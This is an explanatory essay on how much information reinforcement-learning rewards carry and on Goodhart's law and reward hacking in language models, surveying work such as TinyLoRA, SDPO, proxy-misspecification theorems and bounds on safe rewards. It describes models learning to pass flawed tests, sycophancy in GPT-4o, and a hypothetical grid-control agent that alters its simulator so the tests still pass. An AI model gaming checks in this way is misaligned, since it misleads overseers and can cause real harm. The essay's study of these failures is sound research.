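Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) reports that, in reinforcement learning, rank-1 adapters matched full training on two sets of maths problems, within measurement noise. One run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so at 1 bit per attempt the rewards contained at most 320,000 bits. The adapter had 3 million parameters, compared with 8 billion in the whole model, Llama-3.1-8B. In supervised fine-tuning, small adapters fell behind full training once the dataset held more information than they could store.

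The limit of 1 bit follows from the policy gradient. Each update is the advantage multiplied by the gradient of the answer's log-probability. Given the current policy, that gradient depends only on what the model wrote, so all the information about the reward function comes through the advantage. If the advantage can take B different values, it carries at most log₂ B bits, regardless of the model's size. Thinking Machines adds that the limit may apply only to policy gradients. An agent that also learned to predict what it would observe could learn far more from each episode.

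The adapter still had almost ten times as many parameters as the rewards had bits, so this was not a strict test. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, TinyLoRA, that trains far fewer parameters. Before training, TinyLoRA fixes a few directions in which each matrix can change. It then trains only a short list of numbers that set how far the matrix moves along them, and many layers can share the same list.

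Reinforcement learning with 13 trained parameters raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 76% to 91%. With 120 parameters, the score reached 95%. Supervised training on worked solutions reached only 83% and 84% with the same numbers of parameters. The 13 parameters take up 208 bits. The rewards could have supplied up to 90,000 bits, because training used 7,500 problems with four attempts at each in each of three passes. Most of that information was evidently not needed for the improvement.

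Some of the gain on GSM8K may come from learning the expected format, since a table in the same paper lists the untrained model's score as 88.2%, a figure taken from other researchers' tests. The results on harder problems are more convincing. Across six maths tests, including GSM8K, the model averaged 40.3% before training, 50.1% after training 13 parameters and 55.2% after training all 7.6 billion.

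Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. Qwen models may also have seen similar problems in pretraining. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. All these tests were in maths, so they don't show that training 13 parameters could teach a model something it didn't know.

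An update that fits in a few parameters can still be hard to find through training. Bridgewater (2026), an investment firm that has used TinyLoRA, reports that reinforcement learning with very few parameters often gives poor results because the reward is sparse. The firm first trains a model without restricting the number of parameters, then trains a small adapter to imitate that model.

### Few bits, but relevant ones

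Reinforcement learning has nevertheless been very successful with language models. A few hundred training steps can turn a model that rarely solves a type of problem into one that usually does. Ord suspects that the method's inefficiency limits the breadth of what models learn. Pretraining taught models about fashion, Ming dynasty politics and thousands of other subjects that nobody had specifically chosen, whereas reinforcement learning mainly improves the tasks that developers train on. Earlier game-playing systems were similarly narrow. One DeepMind program was superhuman at Go but couldn't play noughts and crosses.

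Some evidence from language models supports this. *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on chemistry questions. Its chemistry accuracy rose from 41.3% to 68.9%, but its average in biology, physics, materials science and tool use rose by only 1.6 points. The leading companies train much larger models on many subjects at once, which may produce more general improvements.

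The main reply to Ord is that some bits matter more than others. A worked solution of 1,000 tokens might contain a few thousand bits, but many of them record choices such as whether the author wrote "so" or "therefore". The single bit from a checker records whether the solution works. Morris and colleagues use this argument to explain why supervised training did so badly with tiny adapters. Nothing in a worked solution marks which features matter, so a model that imitates it has to store the irrelevant ones too. With rewards, the useful features correlate with success over many attempts, and the others average out.

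Ord accepts part of this point, giving the example of the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. The two arguments are compatible, because the relevance of the bits explains why a model that already succeeds sometimes can improve so quickly, while their scarcity explains why it has to succeed sometimes before training starts. A model that knew nothing about language would guess the next token correctly from 100,000 options once in 100,000 attempts, and a right-or-wrong reward would give it about 0.0002 bits per guess.

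The reply also assumes that the reward is correct. If unit tests miss a type of bug, the reward bit indicates only whether a program passes the tests, and training will teach the model to pass them as efficiently as it would have taught it to write good programs. The next section discusses how many bits it would take to specify a reward that is safe to optimise.

### When different mistakes get the same score

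A score can also be too coarse to show what went wrong. *STRIDE* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two students solving 2x + 5 = 13. One writes 2x = 13 + 5, and the other skips the working and writes x = 3. Both steps might score 0.2, but a teacher would tell the first student to subtract 5 instead of adding it, and the second to show the missing steps.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to reasoning being high-dimensional while a score is one-dimensional. But a score with enough decimal places could give every possible mistake its own number. The extra detail would not help with the policy gradient, because the score only sets how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of what the model wrote, and a model that scored 0.2137 could not learn from that number that it should subtract 5.

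The model can still find the right step by trying alternatives and getting a higher score for one of them. As long as some attempts succeed, the many-to-one problem therefore mostly means the model needs more attempts.

Zhang and colleagues use written criticism to make a model more likely to succeed. A second model comments on each step of a failed solution and identifies the first mistake. The first model then restarts from that step and from each earlier one, with the comments in its prompt. The reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. With this method, a small Qwen model scored 84.6% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 74.6% for GRPO and 81.4% for a method that converts the comments into scores. Restarting without comments gave 79.1%, so the comments account for roughly half of the improvement over GRPO.

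### Learning from an error message

Programming environments usually return more than a pass or a fail. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, give the example of a message that reports a division by zero, with the line number and the input that caused it. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), uses such messages in four steps:

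1. The model answers a question.
2. The environment returns feedback, which may be an error message or a correct answer that the same model gave on another attempt.
3. The training program puts the question and the feedback into the model's prompt, and calculates the probabilities that the model would now give to each token of its original answer. The model in this role is called the self-teacher.
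4. Training moves the model's ordinary probabilities, without the feedback, towards those of the self-teacher.

The loss adds up the differences between the two over all the tokens:

ℓ = Σ KL(π(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π(· | x, f, y₍<t₎))

Here x is the question, f is the feedback, y₍<t₎ is the part of the answer before token t, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure of distance that RLHF uses. The program treats the self-teacher's probabilities as fixed, so that training can't reduce the loss by making the self-teacher ignore the feedback.

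In one example, the user asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the model writes a Python range that ends at n + 1 and so includes n. The feedback is "Don't include n." With this feedback, the self-teacher lowers the probability of the tokens that extend the range and leaves most of the others unchanged. If the probability of the plus sign fell from 0.9 to 0.1, its advantage would be ln(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2, while a token whose probability didn't change would have an advantage of zero. GRPO would give every token in the answer the same advantage.

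Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final result with a quarter as many generated answers. It still did better than GRPO when they averaged the advantages over each answer, so that all its tokens got the same advantage. With a weak model of 1.5 billion parameters, SDPO did worse than GRPO, presumably because the model was less able to use the feedback.

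However, the model had trained on the same 131 problems, because Hübotter and colleagues held back half of each problem's test cases but no whole problems. Adhinarta and colleagues repeated the experiment with half of the problems held back, and trained each model four times. The table shows the change in each model's accuracy on the held-back problems, in percentage points.

| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
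|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 |

On the problems it had trained on, Qwen3-8B with SDPO gained 23.1 points on the test cases used in training and 18.4 on the others. The model had therefore learned working solutions to particular problems without improving its general programming ability. SDPO's original advantage over GRPO was real, but it wasn't evidence of such an improvement, and with the two Qwen models it disappeared even on the training problems after about 160 steps.

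Hübotter and colleagues did use separate test questions in science. In science, Adhinarta and colleagues found that the two methods performed similarly in the subject used for training, but SDPO often lowered performance in the other subjects. Training on chemistry with SDPO lowered the average score in the other four subjects by 16.6 points.

### Why a better-informed teacher can give worse lessons

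*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. A model that has seen the solution has no reason to express doubt, so its reasoning contains few words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "check". Without the solution, a model needs to express that doubt to find its mistakes.

Researchers gave a reasoning model 100 maths problems that it found difficult. Without help, it wrote about 13,000 tokens per answer, including 183 expressions of uncertainty. With the full solution in its prompt, it wrote about 1,900 tokens and only 9 such expressions. The researchers then trained copies of the model on 800 answers of each kind, all of them correct. The copy trained on answers written without help scored 51.0% on the AIME 2024 competition, slightly below the original model's 54.8%. The copy trained on answers written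 with the solution scored 20.2%.

SDPO with full solutions as feedback lowered the same model's AIME score by about 40%. The score fell less when the feedback left out the reasoning behind the solution. More information in the feedback made the training worse because the model learned to reason as if it had information it would not have after training.

Li, Xue and colleagues likewise found, in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), that a related method improves reasoning only under narrow conditions. These studies used models with at most 14 billion parameters. Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO's advantage grew with model size, but that comparison also used the training problems, so it is weak evidence that larger models would avoid the failure.

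### Learning from a critic

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reward and adds a written critique. The model makes a first attempt, a critic comments on it, and the model tries again with the comments in its prompt. Users want a good answer the first time, so the aim is to improve first attempts made without a critic. Ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts often fails to do this, because the model can learn to use the comments without learning to answer well on its own.

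One of their methods, also a form of self-distillation, treats the second attempt as if the model had written it in response to the original question. Its update is the average of

(r₁ − b₀) × ∇ln π(y₁ | x₀)

where x₀ is the original question, y₁ is the second attempt, r₁ is its reward and b₀ is the average reward of the first attempts. Suppose one of four first attempts is right, and all four second attempts are. If the baseline were the average of the second attempts, every advantage would be 1 − 1 = 0 and the model would learn nothing. With the average of the first attempts, every advantage is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Unlike SDPO, this method checks whether the feedback led to a correct answer. If a critique misleads the model into a wrong second attempt, training doesn't make that attempt more likely.

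The other method trains the model to predict the critique itself, and maximises

reward − λ × (cross-entropy of the critique)

where λ is a weight that the developers choose. The cross-entropy provides a signal for every token of the critique, even if all of the model's attempts fail.

Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with both methods. The table gives scores for first attempts without a critic, as percentages for the puzzles and maths and on a ten-point scale for the stories.

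| Task | Untrained | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Imitating second attempts | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix (puzzles) | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| MATH500, after training on DeepMath | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

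The gains over GRPO were large on the logic puzzles and much smaller in maths, where the test problems differed more from the training problems. The imitation method did worse when the researchers replaced the critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, so the content of the critique mattered.

The critic had 235 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as the model being trained, so some of the improvement over GRPO with one attempt may come from the critic's greater ability. But GRPO with two attempts also used the critic's comments during training and still did worse than both methods on all four tasks, so the way the model learned from the comments mattered too. A developer training the most capable model in the world would have no stronger model to use as a critic, though people or software could still provide feedback.

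### A richer target, but still one loss

All of these methods still train the model on a single number. SDPO sums the divergences across tokens into one loss, and the critique-predicting method combines the reward and the prediction error into one objective. Hübotter and colleagues also tried a weighted sum of the advantages from SDPO and GRPO, which helped their weakest Qwen3 model but slightly harmed the stronger ones.

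A model can learn more from a loss than from a reward because the training program can calculate the slopes of the loss. When the image classifier mistook a cone for a pedestrian, its loss was 2.30. The object can't be identified as a cone from that number alone, but the program computed the loss from the label, so the gradient raised the score for cone and lowered the other two. When the reward comes from a checker, the program has no formula for how the reward would change if the answer were slightly different, so it can use only the reward's value. The limit of 1 bit per attempt therefore comes from the right-or-wrong reward and the way the policy gradient uses it, not from having a scalar loss.

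A target with more information can still move the model in the wrong direction. Adhinarta and colleagues prove that self-distillation with an ideal self-teacher would move a model's parameters in the same direction as the policy gradient. An ideal teacher multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(r/β), which is also the formula for the best policy in RLHF. They then measured how well the gradients of Qwen3 models matched the direction that would raise the reward on new problems. The self-distillation gradients matched it less well than GRPO's did, and often pointed away from it.

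## Why optimising an incomplete metric can make things worse

A model can get enough information from its reward to keep increasing it and still behave worse, if the reward leaves out something that matters. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart described it in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the example of a university department that maximises its number of publications. Its research improves at first, but its members have limited time, and eventually they flood the journals with variations of the same paper.

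Goodhart's law doesn't specify which measures fail, or how far people can optimise a measure before it fails. Researchers have tried to answer these questions with mathematical models.

### A rare answer with a high reward

Gans gives an example in which a chatbot can answer a prompt in three ways. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature, perhaps a confident tone, that people happened to like in the training data.

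| Answer | Chance before training | True quality | Spurious feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before training, this reward looks good. It correctly ranks A and B, which make up 98% of the answers, and its correlation with quality is 0.88. A tester who reads 20 answers has a two in three chance of never seeing C.

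Training then multiplies the chance of each answer by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This is the formula for the best policy in RLHF. Here β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model, so a smaller β means more optimisation pressure.

| β | A | B | C | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.74 |
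| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.82 |
| 0.035 | 92% | 2% | 7% | 0.619 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.55 |
| Close to 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.40 |

The average reward rises all the way down the table, while the average quality peaks at about 0.86 and then falls. A's reward is 0.14 higher than B's, and C's is only 0.02 higher than A's. Moderate pressure mainly amplifies the larger difference, so it replaces B with A, which is better. Once B has almost disappeared, more pressure replaces A with C, which has a slightly higher reward but lower quality. When β is below about 0.008, the chatbot is worse than it was before training.

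A β of 0.1 would be safe here, but whether a β is small depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 20 and keeping β at 0.1 would have the same result as lowering β to 0.005.

Gans chose the numbers so that optimisation would fail. If C had a reward of 0.61, A would have the highest reward, and the average quality would approach 0.9 as the pressure increased. The outcome under strong pressure depends on the quality of the answer with the highest reward, which a correlation over typical answers doesn't measure.

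### Aims that share resources

Gans's reward overrates one answer. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies metrics that leave out some of the aims altogether. In its example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true utility is the sum of these four attributes. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the example caps the sum of the attributes' squares at 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers use revenue plus engagement quality as their proxy.

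Suppose the system starts with 1 each for revenue and quality and 7 each for diversity and well-being. The squares add up to 100 and the utility is 16. As the system shifts resources towards the two attributes in the proxy, it can reach 5 for all four, which gives the highest possible utility, 20. But the proxy can still increase. If no attribute can go below 0, the proxy is highest when revenue and quality are both 7.07 and the other two are 0. The utility is then only 14.1.

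Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimising a proxy leads to a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends up at its lowest possible value. The proof assumes that each attribute uses up resources and that the proxy rises with each attribute it includes. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

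This doesn't yet prove that the final state is bad. Neth gives an example with two attributes, x and y, whose sum can be at most 5. The true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Moving one unit of resources from x to y raises the true utility by 1, however low x already is, so driving x to its minimum is the right thing to do.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give two conditions that rule out such cases:

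- For any level of utility, the affordable states that reach this level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either unaffordable or worse than that level.
- At least one of the missing attributes can fall low enough to do serious damage.

If both conditions hold and the missing attribute can fall far enough, fully optimising the proxy pushes true utility below any given level. There is also a proof that, without the first condition, fully optimising at least one incomplete proxy does not have this effect. The first condition tends to hold when each attribute has diminishing returns, so that each extra unit of resources adds less utility.

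Neth has two objections. The first condition can hold only if there is no limit to how bad things can get, yet a proxy can also fail when there is a limit. The theorem also doesn't establish that real attributes can fall far enough. In the recommender example, a system that starts with 3 for every attribute has a utility of 12. Optimising the proxy would still drive diversity and well-being to 0, but the utility would rise to 14.1.

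Neth proposes a simpler condition, called Actual Balance. It holds when some attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum today, and every possible state in which that attribute is at its minimum is worse than today. Fully optimising the proxy then leaves people worse off than they are now. This follows almost immediately from the earlier theorem, so the main question is whether the condition holds in a particular case. It probably holds for a taxi company whose formula leaves out safety, because no gain in punctuality would make up for a guaranteed crash. It may not hold if the formula leaves out the cleanliness of the cars, since passengers might accept filthy cars in exchange for much faster trips.

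Both arguments assume that improving one attribute eventually makes another worse. Until then, some aims can support each other. A formula that mentions only energy could also make a taxi more comfortable, because gentle acceleration saves energy. With enough optimisation, however, the taxi would also turn off the heating. The theorems describe the eventual result of optimisation but not how long it takes, so a proxy could still work well for years.

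### Updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main remedy is to change the proxy as circumstances change. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility that a small additional amount of resources would add if the system spent it on that attribute. In the recommender example, an attribute with value s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start, this is 0.5 for revenue and quality and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers were right to put the first two in the proxy. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal. Beyond that point, spending resources on diversity or well-being would do more good, so the designers should stop the system or change the proxy.

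They prove that if the proxy always contains the most sensitive attributes, each small step of optimisation raises the true utility. This continues until the most sensitive attribute outside the proxy is as sensitive as those in it. The proof requires the system to be efficient, meaning it lowers the missing attributes only to free resources for the ones in the proxy. An inefficient system might destroy most of the content's diversity for a tiny gain in revenue. If people can't rule that out, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch the system off immediately. People must also be able to intervene before the system has changed the world very much, and the system must not stop them.

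A stronger result is possible if the system can keep every attribute outside the proxy constant. The designers can then always build the proxy from the two attributes where resources do the most and the least good, so that the system moves resources from the second to the first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process converges to the best possible state.

Neth points out that people use proxies because some attributes are hard to measure. To find the sensitivities, designers would have to measure every attribute and know how much each contributes to the true utility. If they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. Keeping an attribute constant is also difficult if nobody can measure it.

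Neth suggests a more modest strategy of optimising the best available proxy, stopping when things seem to be getting worse, and then looking for a better proxy. This requires only a sense of whether the true utility is rising or falling. It may miss the best state, but it limits the damage if people notice the decline in time. OpenAI, for example, released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o before recognising how sycophantic it was.

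### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Designers wouldn't have to keep correcting a proxy if they could find one that was simpler than the true reward but never misleading. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues ask when such a proxy exists. They call a proxy hackable if, for some pair of policies, it scores the first higher while the true reward scores the second higher. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising its score can never lower the true reward.

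Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. Whenever this proxy scores one set of clean rooms higher than another, the higher-scoring set contains at least as many rooms.

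Designers can also try to simplify a reward by ignoring differences in value. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that counts each room as 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 points instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, because it scores the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5 points, higher than the kitchen alone.

These safe simplifications fail once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. The proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom gives the first policy 1 point and the second 0.9, but the first is worth 1 point to the owner and the second 1.9.

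Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If every random policy is available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. The reason is easiest to see when the agent chooses between whole policies at random, so that its expected score is the average of their scores, weighted by how often it uses each.

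Suppose the true reward ranks policy P above policy Q, but the proxy scores them equally. Unless the proxy gives every policy the same score, some third policy R scores higher or lower than both. If R scores lower, an agent can use P nearly all the time and R very rarely. The proxy scores this mixture below Q, but if R is rare enough, the true reward still ranks it above Q. If R scores higher, the agent can mix a little of it into Q. The proxy then scores the mixture above P, although the true reward still ranks P higher. So a proxy that ignores even one difference between policies, but doesn't score them all equally, ranks some pair the wrong way round. The same argument works with the two rewards exchanged, so an unhackable proxy must also give equal scores to policies that the true reward scores equally.

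Considering only nearly optimal policies, or only policies with almost no randomness, doesn't help, because the agent can still vary its probabilities slightly in every direction, and that is enough for the proof. But for any finite list with at least two policies that behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that ranks the listed policies differently from the true reward without scoring them all the same. This could be useful to a company choosing between ten tested driving policies. Gradient descent, however, changes a network's probabilities continuously, so it doesn't choose from a short list.

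The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. One misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the difference between them is tiny and training would never produce either. The definition also counts harmless disagreements. A proxy for washing dishes gives no points for solving climate change, but an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while it learns to wash dishes. Nearly every useful proxy is therefore hackable, including those that work well in practice. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for all policies, but it doesn't predict how often training will make things worse.

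### Why the largest errors matter

Whether optimising an incomplete metric makes things worse depends partly on how errors are distributed among the highest scores. Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus an error, and training selects candidates with ever higher scores. A very high score can come from very high quality, a very large error, or a combination of the two. Which is most likely depends on the tails of the quality and error distributions, which describe how quickly extreme values become rare.

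The normal distribution, or bell curve, has light tails. The probability of a value more than 3 standard deviations above the mean is about 1 in 740, and for more than 6 standard deviations it is about 1 in a billion. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are much more common. For example, an error twice as large might be only four times as rare.

If quality and error are independent and follow the same normal distribution with a mean of 0, a candidate with a score of 4 has an average quality of 2, and one with a score of 8 has an average quality of 4. On average, half of any increase in the score comes from higher quality, so further optimisation keeps helping. If quality has a heavy tail and error has a light one, almost all of the increase at high scores comes from higher quality.

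Now suppose that quality follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the probability of an error larger than x is 1/(100x²) for any x above 0.1. Candidates with scores above 2 have an average quality of about 2. But quality exceeds 10 only about once in 10²³ cases, while the error exceeds 10 once in 10,000. Almost every candidate with a score above 10 therefore has a large error, and their average quality is only about 0.2. For scores above 100, it is about 0.02. Selecting for higher scores improves quality at first, but selecting for extreme scores is hardly better than picking at random.

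If quality and error are independent, average quality can't fall below its starting level, because higher quality always makes it easier to reach a given score. Optimisation can do worse than no optimisation only if large errors occur together with low quality. Answer C in Gans's example had both. All the rewards in that example were between 0 and 1, so keeping rewards within a fixed range doesn't prevent the problem.

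*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) summarises theorems by El-Mhamdi and Hoang and by Majka and El-Mhamdi on the correlation between the proxy and the true goal among the highest-scoring candidates. When the goal has a heavier tail than the error (the difference between the proxy and the goal), optimisation remains useful (benign Goodhart). As the error's tail gets heavier, the correlation first falls to zero (weak Goodhart) and then becomes negative (strong Goodhart). In the strong case, further optimisation lowers the average value of the true goal, sometimes without limit. The proofs cover only certain families of distributions.

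A correlation near zero is not enough to conclude that optimisation is useless, which is how Maier and colleagues describe it in the weak case. In the example with two identical normal distributions, the top candidates' average quality keeps rising by half a point for every point of score, even though the correlation between their scores and quality also approaches zero. The correlation falls because their scores become almost equal while their quality still varies.

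Maier and colleagues argue that the strong case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI systems. Human preferences have many dimensions that no proxy constrains, so the error can grow along any of them. Because nobody can write down the true goal, nobody can calculate in advance where optimisation will start to do harm. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation, such as stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin.

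There is a good case that nobody can rule out strong Goodhart in advance, but this doesn't show that it is likely. Instead of relying on a calculation made beforehand, developers can ask people to check the highest-scoring outputs at intervals during training, and stop when these get worse. This works only if people can tell when the outputs get worse, and if the damage is still reversible by then.

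### How many bits a safe reward needs

A designer could also try to make the proxy so detailed that even a perfect optimiser would do no harm with it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a lower bound on the information this would take. The theorem covers only rewards that depend on outcomes, such as whether an agent cured a disease, and not on how the agent acted, so it does not apply to training a system to imitate human actions.

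Marklund and colleagues start their argument by comparing two robots. An untrained robot with random parameters falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen reward would rearrange the world into whatever state earned the most reward, and people would almost certainly hate the result. The second robot is dangerous because it is competent at pursuing the wrong goal. The researchers place a safety threshold between the values of these two outcomes and call anything below it catastrophic.

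They prove that if an agent optimises a proxy perfectly and its average result is at or above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least this much information about the true reward:

bits ≥ (1/a) × [v log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b))]

The three inputs are:

- v, the safety threshold, on a scale where the best conceivable outcome has a value of 1.
- b, the baseline, which is the average true value of optimising a reward chosen without any knowledge of what people want, plus half a standard deviation.
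- a, the attainability, which is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face.

The part in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins that come up heads with probabilities v and b. It is roughly the information needed to identify a safe outcome when most outcomes are bad. The factor 1/a is necessary because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable. In a simplified version of the proof, each outcome has one of a million labels, and only outcomes with one particular label will be attainable. For most of the million labels, a safe proxy therefore has to give a safe outcome the highest score among the outcomes with that label.

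Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the baseline is 0.01 and the attainability is one in a million. The part in brackets is 0.5 × log₂ 50 + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or 2.33 bits, so the proxy needs at least 2.33 million bits, which is about 290 kilobytes, the size of a small photo. A comparison between two answers gives at most 1 bit, so human raters would need to make at least 2.3 million comparisons, which a large company could afford. The 2.33 million bits is only a lower limit, and a proxy with more information could still be unsafe.

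The result depends much more on the attainability than on the other two inputs.

| Threshold | Baseline | Attainability | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 290 kilobytes |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 690 kilobytes |
| 0.5 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1.1 megabytes |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a billion | 290 megabytes |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 290 petabytes |

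Because the baseline enters through a logarithm, it matters little unless it is unimaginably small. Marklund and colleagues have such cases in mind when they describe a coding agent that manages software for a business. An outcome in their example is a record of everything the agent will observe, including users' requests and test logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of them.

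But describing an outcome completely usually takes far more information than picking out a safe one. If 1 in 100 outcomes is safe, about 7 bits are enough to pick one out, however long its full description is. The formula gives a terabyte per outcome only if the baseline is about 1 in 2^(16 trillion). Safe outcomes may be that rare among all conceivable records, since nearly all of these are meaningless noise, but that is an assumption about how value is distributed and doesn't follow from the length of the records.

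### Do similar outcomes have similar value?

Attainability, by contrast, can easily become tiny. Suppose the record of what happens includes 100 fair coin tosses that the agent can't influence. Even if the agent controls everything else, its chance of bringing about any particular record is at most 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. With the original threshold and baseline, the minimum rises to about 3 × 10³⁰ bits.

A designer can't really need this much information, because nobody cares how the coins land. A reward that ignores them would be just as good and no longer than before. The theorem gives such a large number because it assumes that the true reward of each outcome is independent of all the others. Under that assumption, learning that one record is safe reveals nothing about another that differs by a single coin toss. Human values don't fit this assumption, since a city without blackouts is good whatever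 colour its buses are. A reward model can learn such regularities from examples.

Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and prove a second version of the theorem, which sorts outcomes into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, and the values of different groups are independent. The formula stays the same, except that a is now the probability of reaching any outcome in a given group. With the coins, each group would contain all 2¹⁰⁰ sequences, and the extra factor would disappear.

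They nevertheless doubt that grouping helps much in practice. If the agent's actions completely determine the outcome, and similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable, then reaching a group is no easier than reaching one of its members. This follows from their assumptions, but those assumptions can fail, as they do with the coins. An agent can always reach some record with the right software and some sequence of tosses, but it can't choose the sequence. Like the coin tosses, much of what an agent observes is unpredictable and has little effect on whether the outcome is good.

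The number of bits a safe reward needs therefore depends on the number of independent judgements in human values, which nobody has measured. If there are a few million, ordinary text may already contain the information. Toby Ord's estimate of 3 bits per token in pretraining implies that about 800,000 tokens contain 2.3 million bits, although only some of those bits concern what people want. If values vary unpredictably across situations that nobody has experienced, the number of judgements could be far larger.

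### Does anything optimise this well?

The theorem also assumes that the agent knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest possible proxy score. In Gans's example, this would mean always choosing answer C. But Maier and colleagues list three reasons why a trained model almost never reaches the optimum of its objective: a network of limited size can't represent every policy, training data are finite, and the search stops before finding the best parameters. Developers also often penalise a model for moving away from its starting point. Marklund and colleagues also prove that an agent with suitably limited capabilities can benefit from a proxy with very little information.

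Current models can therefore be safe with rewards that fall far short of the bound. This is less reassuring about future systems, because developers are trying to remove the limits that Maier and colleagues describe. A proxy that works for today's model may fail for a more capable one.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of power cuts and on whether the code passes simulated tests. An incompetent agent would struggle to get any change to the code accepted. A highly capable one might notice that most power cuts come from protective shutdowns, raise the limits that trigger them, and alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. Both changes would raise the reward and make a catastrophic blackout more likely. The designers could forbid these changes if they thought of them, but they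 would also have to anticipate every other such trick.

The theorem also assumes that designers write the reward once, before the agent learns about its environment. If people could revise the reward during use, they could respond to situations as they arose instead of planning for every contingency. The agent could also ask them about outcomes it was unsure of. Marklund and colleagues recommend research on such methods and on models that developers train with a reward and then deploy with fixed parameters. Once deployed, these models no longer explicitly maximise anything, but it is an open question whether they would still behave as if they did.

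## Reward hacking measured in language models

Measuring how true quality changes with optimisation pressure would require people to judge answers from many versions of a chatbot, and small differences in quality take many judgements to detect. To avoid this, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used another model in place of human judges.

### A model as the gold standard

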